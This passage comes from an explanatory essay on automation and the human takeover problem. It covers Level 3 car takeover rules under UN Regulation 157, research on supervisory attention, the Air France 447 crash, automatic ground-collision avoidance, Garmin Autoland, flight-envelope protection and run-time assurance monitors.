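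If the stalled lorry from the earlier stopping-distance example first becomes visible at 60 metres, and the takeover request comes only then, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will reach the lorry in 3.6 seconds. About a fifth of drivers would not yet have touched the controls.

Most of the others would not have time to stop either. Braking from 60 kilometres an hour takes about 20 metres on a dry road and 35 metres on a wet one, using the same friction values as before. To stop short of the lorry, a driver would have to brake within 2.4 seconds on the dry road or 1.5 seconds on the wet one. Half the drivers would brake too late on the dry road, and about five in six on the wet one. A few might steer around the lorry instead. These figures also exclude any braking by the automation. A working system should brake, but the fog that triggered the request may also have hidden the lorry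 from its sensors.

Here, the car has to ask the driver to take over when it predicts that conditions are becoming dangerous, before any obstacle is in view. Predicting the driver's takeover time more accurately wouldn't give the driver any more time. The evidence of danger might be a forecast, a warning from vehicles ahead or a steady fall in the distance at which the cameras pick up lane lines. To give 10 seconds' notice, the car must make the request 167 metres before the hazard at 60 kilometres an hour, and 361 metres before it at 130. Alternatively, the car can slow down while it waits for the driver to respond. At about 22 kilometres an hour, it takes 10 seconds to cover 60 metres.

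### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. The amended text, in force since 4 January 2023, allows up to 130. Any system that drives faster than 60 must be able to change lanes on its own to reach a safer stopping place.

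The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". After issuing one, the system must keep driving and still brake for obstacles. It may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop yet. If the driver doesn't respond, the car goes through the following stages.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual warning, with a sound or vibration. Any film on the car's own screens stops. |
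| 4 s at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include a vibration or jolt. |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre": turn on the hazard lights and brake to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and leave the hazard lights on. The driver cannot use the system again until the engine has been restarted. |

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car that waits 10 seconds at constant speed and then brakes at this rate travels about 520 metres before it stops. The 10 seconds is the minimum time the car waits for the driver before it begins stopping, and does not show that every driver can take over safely within that time. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once.

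This arrangement is much safer than one in which the automation switches off, because the car stops if the driver never responds. The car should choose the stopping place with the lowest risk, but if it cannot change lanes, it may have to stop in its current lane, even in fog.

The rules are stricter for events known in advance. Before a motorway exit, for example, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. The regulation classes bad weather as an "unplanned event", for which the car must issue the request "upon detection". It also requires, in general terms, that the driver have sufficient time and that the car adapt its speed to the weather. But if the system detects the fog late, the request will also be late, as the warnings were in the Tesla crashes.

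The car also has to monitor the driver. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. These checks should catch many sleeping drivers, but they may miss a driver absorbed in a film, who still blinks and moves their head.

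When a driver responds to a takeover request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A camera can detect where the driver is looking but not whether they have understood the situation, and fog makes that understanding harder.

### The cars that used it

Few manufacturers ever sold Level 3 cars, and the two best-known systems are disappearing. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has since left its system, Personal Pilot L3, out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, but is still developing the technology.

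Mercedes dropped its Drive Pilot system from the updated S-Class, and in April S&P Global (2026) expected the updated EQS to lose it too. In November, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* said both companies had left Level 3 for the time being.

Neither system offered much help in hazardous conditions. BMW's worked only up to 60 kilometres an hour, and BMWBLOG reported that it did not work in rainy or wintry conditions below 3°C. Drive Pilot reached 95 kilometres an hour in Germany, but in the United States it was limited to clear daylight, 40 miles an hour and certain highways in California and Nevada, according to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

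Such limits prevent the automation from being used for most driving in bad weather, but the driver still has to take over when the weather changes during a trip. They also made the product less useful. S&P Global reported that BMW's system, which cost €6,000 to €7,000, regularly deactivated and failed to meet customers' expectations.

Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles (130 kilometres) an hour, according to WardsAuto. In the meantime, the company is turning to an advanced Level 2 system that works on city streets and motorways but requires the driver to supervise it the whole time.

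## Why supervising pilots lose track of the situation

After supervising the automation for a long time, drivers of Level 2 cars and airline crews in cruise can lack the awareness and recent practice they need to take over well.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and varied how much of the decision-making was done by an expert system, a program that recommends choices. When the program failed, people who had left most of the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed as much of the information as the others but understood less of what it meant. The researchers thought this was mainly because people process information less deeply when they passively watch a machine decide than when they have to decide themselves.

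Supervision also breaks down in more specific ways, and curing one of them may not help with the rest.

### Fading attention and misplaced trust

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed signals on their screens, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and pressed a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came early. Watching a dial is duller than watching a road, and these percentages don't apply directly to pilots. But the volunteers had something to detect every two or three minutes on average, while a pilot may wait years for a serious failure.

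People also watch less closely when a machine seems dependable, which researchers call complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked 24 people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed the same, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges did so well in either case. Those with several tasks seem to have directed their limited attention where they thought it was needed, which is sensible unless the system misses something important.

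Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 on students monitoring a simulated flight, some with an automatic warning aid and some without. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although accurate gauges showed it was wrong. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed no sign of a fire.

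### Modes, skills and startle

An autopilot has different modes, such as holding a height, climbing at a set rate or following a path down to a runway. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another. In 1994, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight that included unusual demands. Most pilots coped with routine work, but when they had to abandon a take-off, most did not disconnect the autothrottle, which could then have pushed the engine power back up.

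*Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) describes how a similar misunderstanding contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The weather was good and every system worked as designed. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the crew tried several autopilot modes to bring it down. One of these, combined with a pilot pulling the throttles back to idle, left the autothrottle in a "hold" state in which it no longer kept the aircraft from flying too slowly. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and the aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, killing three people.

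Manual flying skills fade unevenly. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning the instruments and handling the controls, but still did both fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who often practise hand-flying could still lose these mental skills if they think about other things whenever the autopilot is on.

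Startle is the body's reflex to a sudden stimulus such as a loud alarm, while surprise is the discovery that events don't match what a person expected. Either can disrupt a well-practised response. In a 2013 study by Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that they had to practise regularly. Nearly all of them responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A good result in a scheduled check is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will react to an unexpected emergency in flight.

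### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. The fullest account of the crash is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The investigators worked from flight recorders that search teams raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

At about 2 a.m., with the Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet, the captain went to rest. He left two co-pilots to cross a belt of tropical storms and gave them no specific instructions. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 hours of flying experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547. At about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid a storm on the radar.

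An A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked them. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law", in which they prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, to a form of "alternate law" without that protection.

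The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The co-pilot took the controls, moved his sidestick sharply from side to side and pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings and began reading out fault messages. He then noticed the climb and told the co-pilot several times to descend. The co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

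Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started again, this time sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full power and continued to pull the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet a minute. The air was meeting the wings at an angle of more than 40 degrees, far too steep for them to support the aircraft. None of the three pilots said anything about a stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with both engines working normally, and everyone aboard died.

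### What caused the stall

The ice started the sequence by making the left-hand speed display read incorrectly for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds, but it did not put the aircraft into a stall. In BEA's simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its height and the angle of its nose changed little. At first, the crew needed to do little more than keep the wings level.

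The cockpit's design made the problem hard to recognise. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display a message about it. The crew saw only the consequences, as a changing list of failures. One alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear. The monitoring pilot also could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick.

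The flight director probably made matters worse. It displays crossbars that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared automatically in a different mode. For ten seconds they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later, as the aircraft stalled, a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither co-pilot mentioned the change of mode. The co-pilot at the controls may have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude.

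The stall warning had a dangerous flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle sensors' readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Deep in the stall, the correct action of pushing the nose down made the readings valid again and set off the alarm, and pulling the nose up stopped it. On at least two occasions the co-pilot appears to have responded to the returning alarm by pulling up. But this flaw can't explain why the aircraft stalled, and by the time it took effect the crew had little chance of recovering.

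Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew it was coming. In the thin air at cruising altitude, the margin before a stall is much smaller and the controls need gentler handling. In the previous 30 days, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing.

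The Flight 447 crew's part is easier to judge by comparison with other crews who met the same fault. The BEA studied 13 earlier losses of reliable airspeed on A330s and the similar A340. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. No crew carried out the memorised procedure, which includes setting a fixed nose angle and engine power, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. In one case the false speeds lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Flight 447. Most aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their starting altitude, and five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning.

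It was therefore normal for pilots not to use the procedure, but unusual for them to hold the nose up through a long stall warning. Even the first sharp pull had a precedent in 2003, when both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up after their autopilot disconnected, one of them pulling the stick as far as it would go. They pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet.

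These comparisons are biased towards crews who survived. Investigators included only events for which they had the crew's account, so an accident that killed the crew could not be among the 13. The sample shows that ordinary crews could survive the fault, but not how often they would fail to do so. The co-pilot's inputs put the aircraft into the stall, but the missing message, the misleading crossbars and the gaps in training all made his error harder to notice and correct.

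In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". They found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes caused the crash. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

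The ruling is consistent with the investigators' account of how the aircraft stalled. The judges accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but treated those errors as part of a sequence of events that the companies could have stopped. Airbus had worked on the probes before the accident, and the first aircraft received the replacement model on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off.

### Strong until something unexpected happens

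Mohrmann, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that accidents like this one follow from the way airlines have made flying safe. Airlines train crews to recognise a situation and carry out the matching procedure, and automation handles most of the rest. This works very well in foreseen situations. But it gives pilots little practice in working out what is happening when no procedure seems to fit, while the aircraft's systems grow more complex and harder to understand. Crew and aircraft together become brittle, performing well within familiar limits but failing abruptly beyond them.

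One part of the argument is that long experience of reliable aircraft erodes pilots' knowledge and flexibility, so that even a known fault can baffle them. The other is that some modern faults are obscure and would be hard for any crew to diagnose. Flight 447 fits the first part better, because Airbus had discussed with airlines, a year before the accident, the loss of airspeed readings and the startle it could cause.

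David Woods, who studies complex systems at Ohio State University, told a pilots' forum in 2012 that researchers had warned of eroding skills and a brittle safety model since the mid-1990s (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Top-Level Automation*). Like Bainbridge, Woods thought the problem would grow because the automation worked so well.

Mohrmann also discusses the fatal crash of AirAsia Flight 8501 in 2014. A warning about the rudder system kept returning. After the fourth one, the captain used circuit breakers to reset two flight computers, something Airbus did not list as permitted in flight. This disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection, and the crew lost control.

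In 2016, a faulty sensor on a West Air Sweden cargo jet made the attitude indicator on the captain's display wrongly show the nose rising rapidly. A function meant to simplify the display then removed the message that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. Pilots learn to trust the attitude indicator over their own senses. The captain followed the display's cue to push the nose down, and the aircraft crashed less than two minutes later.

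In 2010, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, and the crew faced 53 fault messages. A demanding training exercise might have two or three. The crew worked out what still functioned, instead of concentrating on what had failed, and landed safely. By coincidence, three additional experienced pilots were in the cockpit, so the case is weak evidence of what two pilots could do.

Cases chosen to illustrate brittleness cannot show how common it is, because they leave out most of the unexpected failures that procedure-trained crews handled well. They also cannot show that different training would have changed the outcome, because each accident had several causes.

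But closer compliance might have saved three of these flights. The AirAsia captain departed from approved procedures, the Asiana crew used a mode outside their airline's standard approach, and the crew of Flight 447 never began the procedure for unreliable speeds. Mohrmann regards the AirAsia reset as badly supported improvisation by a crew used to following instructions. That is plausible, but if compliance can be blamed both when crews follow procedures and when they break them, the theory is hard to test with accidents alone.

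Defenders of standard procedures can point to the safety record. In 2019, airlines had 1.13 accidents per million flights, about 60% fewer than in 2001. At that rate, a pilot who made 15,000 flights in a career would have less than a 2% chance of being in an accident. Procedures save effort, help pilots who have never met work together, and make it easier for one pilot to notice another's slip. A crew that investigated every alarm from scratch would lose time in an engine fire. Better aircraft and equipment also helped lower the accident rate, but Mohrmann accepts that compliance with procedures accounts for much of the improvement.

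For that reason, the "Airmanship 2.0" proposal keeps the procedures. Pilots would start by assuming they might not understand the situation, then move to a set procedure once they recognised it. Nobody has yet tested whether crews trained this way do better, or how much time the extra thinking would take.

### Testing the remedies

Researchers have tested some narrower remedies. In 2018, Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots in a simulator, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied exercises in an unpredictable order. The second group did better when a new problem later surprised both groups. In 2020, Landman and colleagues tested a short routine in which startled pilots calm themselves and take stock before acting. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions, but tended to do worse at the most urgent first actions. Such a routine suits faults that leave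 time to think, but could be harmful when pilots must act immediately.

Regular spells of manual control can help people monitor automation. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures after handing it back. Practice in manual flying also has to cover the situations that are dangerous. Crews can hand-fly an approach on an ordinary day, but they get almost no chance to hand-fly at cruising height, so BEA recommended regular exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. At the 2012 forum reported by Rosenkrans, Boeing chief pilot Mike Carriker suggested that pilots should hand-fly what the automation normally flies, so that they already know which nose angles to expect when it drops out.

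Better displays could help pilots before they have to take over. The crew of Flight 447 had no direct way to see the angle at which the air met the wings, so the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an instrument that shows it, though pilots would still have to look at the instrument and believe it.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a display of the automation's confidence in its ability to drive, with 59 drivers in a simulated car travelling through snow. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less. The benefit depends on the display being accurate. If snow blinded the car's sensors without lowering the displayed confidence, drivers who had learned to rely on the display might be looking away from the road when they needed to take over.

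## When automation takes control from the pilot

The case for letting automation take control is strongest when the pilot is unconscious or has too little time for anyone to react, because better training and displays cannot help such a pilot and leaving them in charge means accepting the crash. The case is weaker when the pilot is awake and has time to act, because the pilot may know something the automation does not.

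### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second. To recover, it follows part of a circle until it is level. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force five times the aircraft's weight. About 1 g of this only offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path. The radius of the circle is

r = v²/(4g) = 200²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres

and the height lost is

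r(1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 metres

The pull-up takes about four seconds. Until it begins, the aircraft loses another 141 metres every second.

| Delay before the pull-up | Height lost during the delay | Total height lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 300 m |
| 0.5 s | 70 m | 370 m |
| 2 s (an alert pilot who has to notice the danger) | 280 m | 580 m |
| 24 s (a pilot who blacks out and wakes confused) | 3,400 m | 3,700 m |

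An aircraft loses almost as much height during a two-second delay as during the pull-up itself. At 400 metres, a computer that reacts in half a second can save the aircraft, but a pilot who needs two seconds cannot, however skilled.

A real dive gives a rough check on the formula. In March 2021, the pilot of an F-22 fighter lost sight of another aircraft during combat practice over the Pacific and flew into a dive while looking for it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that automation took control at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed about 800 miles an hour. The aircraft levelled out at 1,730 feet, having lost 850 metres, compared with the formula's prediction of about 840. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes a constant speed and a full 5 g from the start, and allows no time to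 roll upright.

### How ground-collision avoidance works

Flying a working aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the US Air Force first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed its collision-avoidance research, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often found that warnings came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

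In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which works as follows.

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map. The software scans the ground ahead and draws a profile of its highest points.
3. The software constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately.
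4. When that path is about to touch the terrain profile, the system acts. Just beforehand, arrowheads converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
5. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.
6. The pilot can pull harder during the recovery, as the first pilot it saved did, reaching 7 g. The pilot can also override the system.

The timing in step 4 made automatic recovery acceptable to pilots. In tests where pilots flew at the ground from many angles, Burns's team found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who is still diving at that point has almost certainly missed something. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to respond, but a skilled pilot may still be diving on purpose then.

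Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, reported 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560 pull-ups. The tests cannot rule out rarer failures, or failures that occur only in untested conditions.

Other forces are adopting similar systems. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes one for the US Marine Corps' older F/A-18s, which was due to enter service in 2026. It cannot move the manual throttles, so it recovers the aircraft using only the flight controls. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry signed a contract to equip its F-16s with a system that can take over from an unconscious pilot, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

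### How many pilots has it saved?

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, once credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory later raised the total in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher figure, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives an even higher one.

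| Count | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, earlier | 10 F-16s | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, later | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| The Aviationist | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. The extra pilot in the first three rows is probably the second person in a two-seat F-16. The laboratory's later count probably adds one F-22 to its earlier total, since in 2022 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving 11 pilots in F-16s and one in an F-22. Two F-16s in The Aviationist's count from the same year still can't be explained without a list of the individual cases.

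The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about what counts as a save in an F-22. Both accept the case from Alaska in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot in cloud rolled the aircraft past the vertical and automation recovered it about 2,600 feet above the ground. The Safety Center also counts the 2021 dive over the Pacific and a 2016 event over the Gulf of Mexico. Lockheed Martin counts neither, citing an analysis by a different safety office in the Defense Department.

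In the 2016 event, the pilot heard an alert at 1,540 feet, while descending at 9,400 feet a minute, and recovered without automation taking control. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot was disoriented and had not noticed the descent. At that rate the aircraft was ten seconds from the water, so the pilot might have noticed in time without the alert. If the alert did prevent a crash, the event supports the claim that a good warning can save an aircraft, which is weaker than the claim that automation should take control.

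The F-22's version of the system activates at a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot and does not scan the terrain, so an activation alone does not show that a crash was imminent. Lockheed Martin said it lacked the recorded data for its usual analysis.

Crediting the automation with a save requires estimating what the pilot would otherwise have done. The estimate is most convincing when the pilot was unconscious. Two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with it. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Safety Center explained that the pilots' own actions would have come too late.

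The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. A count of saves cannot confirm that percentage, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

### Autoland's first emergency

In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with its crew unresponsive before crashing. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, to develop Autoland for small aircraft. Anyone aboard can start it with a button, and it can start on its own if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

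Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland and a related emergency descent system engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and began broadcasting "pilot incapacitation".

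Both pilots were conscious, but they could not change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland, so they could talk only on the emergency channel. The tower controller could not reach them but cleared them to land on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft landed safely.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on why the crew left Autoland on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland was also "all-or-nothing", so they could not use only some of its functions. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

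The pilots exercised judgement when they weighed the weather, the terrain and an unexplained fault, and decided to let the automation fly while they watched it. This account comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the debate.

A reader responding to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* objected to the decision because Autoland had kept the aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes to cross the mountains, when a conscious crew could have turned towards lower ground to the west and descended sooner. The crew were wearing masks, so the delay was less dangerous than it would have been for people without oxygen. But the pilots could not correct Autoland's route without giving up the rest of its help, which is a real disadvantage of an all-or-nothing system.

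Garmin designed Autoland for when the crew cannot fly the aircraft. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system because a flight without a capable pilot otherwise has little chance of ending well. The approved flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

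A hypothetical example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose Autoland fails once in 1,000 landings. If nobody on board can fly the aircraft, Autoland cuts the risk of a crash from near certainty to one in 1,000. But if a conscious crew would crash only once in 10,000 such emergencies, handing over to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely, unless the crew catch its failures. The King Air crew were trying to catch them, but the manual gives a monitoring pilot little help. For example, it does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around.

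US rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight and allow that pilot to break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current judged that investigators would almost certainly have faulted the pilots if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not the pilots had the information to supervise the system properly. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told the publication that only people, or organisations made up of people, can be accountable. By that standard, the manufacturer could share the blame. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, asked what information and control a person must have to be fairly held accountable.

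By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and this was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success shows that the system can work outside tests, but it is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

### Limits on what the pilot can command

Auto GCAS and Autoland take full control of the aircraft, while flight-envelope protection leaves the pilot flying and blocks only commands that would exceed the aircraft's safe range of speeds, angles and loads, called its envelope. It suits aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces.

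On an Airbus A320 in normal law, the computers limit the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load to 2.5 g, and prevent a stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull the stick all the way back and climb about as steeply as the wings allow. Without this protection, the pilot would have to pull hard while staying just short of a stall, which is difficult to do when frightened.

Boeing took a different approach with the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed that limit. This gives a confused pilot less protection, but allows a pilot to overstress the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain.

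Fixed limits both helped and hindered the captain of US Airways Flight 1549. The A320's protection kept it from stalling as it slowed over the Hudson River, but US investigators found that the computers also reduced the effect of the captain's last pull on the stick before touchdown.

An older and more contentious accident happened in 1988, when an A320 flying as Air France Flight 296 made a low, slow pass at an air show and hit trees beyond the runway, killing three people. The official investigation blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly and adding power too late. Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* instead attributes the loss of control to an autopilot that did not obey the pilot's command to pull up. But the flight-control computers, not an autopilot, limited the nose angle, because the wings were already close to a stall. If the computers had let the nose rise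 further, the aircraft might well have stalled into the trees.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but the same design, which engineers call run-time assurance, can also supervise software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on tests with the VISTA F-16 research jet, notes that run-time assurance can oversee complex flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify.

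*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally flies the aircraft, while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, a switch transfers control to a backup controller with a single function, such as rolling level and pulling up. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are much simpler than the main controller.

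The guarantee holds only if the monitor switches while the backup can still succeed. In the 45-degree dive, a backup that needs 300 metres will fail if the monitor switches at 250. Another version continually computes a safe path and stores the latest one, so the aircraft always has one to follow and does not need a verified backup.

A switch makes an abrupt change. Other designs adjust the controller's commands gradually, and one way to do this is with a control barrier function, the method tested on the VISTA jet. As a simplified example, let h be the height above a chosen floor, and require that

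rate of descent ≤ k × h

If k is 0.2 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the floor may descend at up to 200 metres a second, but one 100 metres above it may descend at no more than 20. The filter leaves any slower descent alone and slows a faster one just enough to satisfy the rule. An aircraft that obeys the rule gets ever closer to the floor without crossing it. A real filter must also allow for the time an aircraft takes to change its rate of descent.

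### False activation and bad data

A trusted monitor can act wrongly if its measurements are wrong. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent the flight-control computers brief false readings of the angle at which the air was meeting the wings. The computers' filter for such spikes failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers twice pushed the nose down in level cruise, as if to prevent a stall. Australian investigators found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A strapped-in fighter pilot would probably have been unharmed, so a rate of false activation that is tolerable in a fighter may be far too high for an airliner.

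Comparing sensors does not always identify the faulty ones. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position during the climb out of Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed and disregarded the third, which was correct. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick. He had to hold it back until the crew switched off part of the air-data system, which disabled the automatic protection that was pushing the nose down. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system that relied on a single sensor contributed to two fatal crashes.

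Designers can switch the protection off when its sensors disagree, but this leaves the pilot unprotected during a fault. On Air France Flight 447, the computers withdrew stall protection just before the co-pilot pulled the nose up. If designers leave the protection on, it may act on wrong data. More varied sensors make both problems less likely. An angle sensor and an airspeed probe can both ice up, but an estimate of speed from satellite navigation and forecast winds does not depend on either.

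Auto GCAS has similar weaknesses. A wrong position or an outdated terrain map could make it pull up too late or for no reason. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor, Huang Yang-te, warned against blaming the crash on its absence. He said the system depends on the mission computer and would not have worked if the computer had failed (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026).

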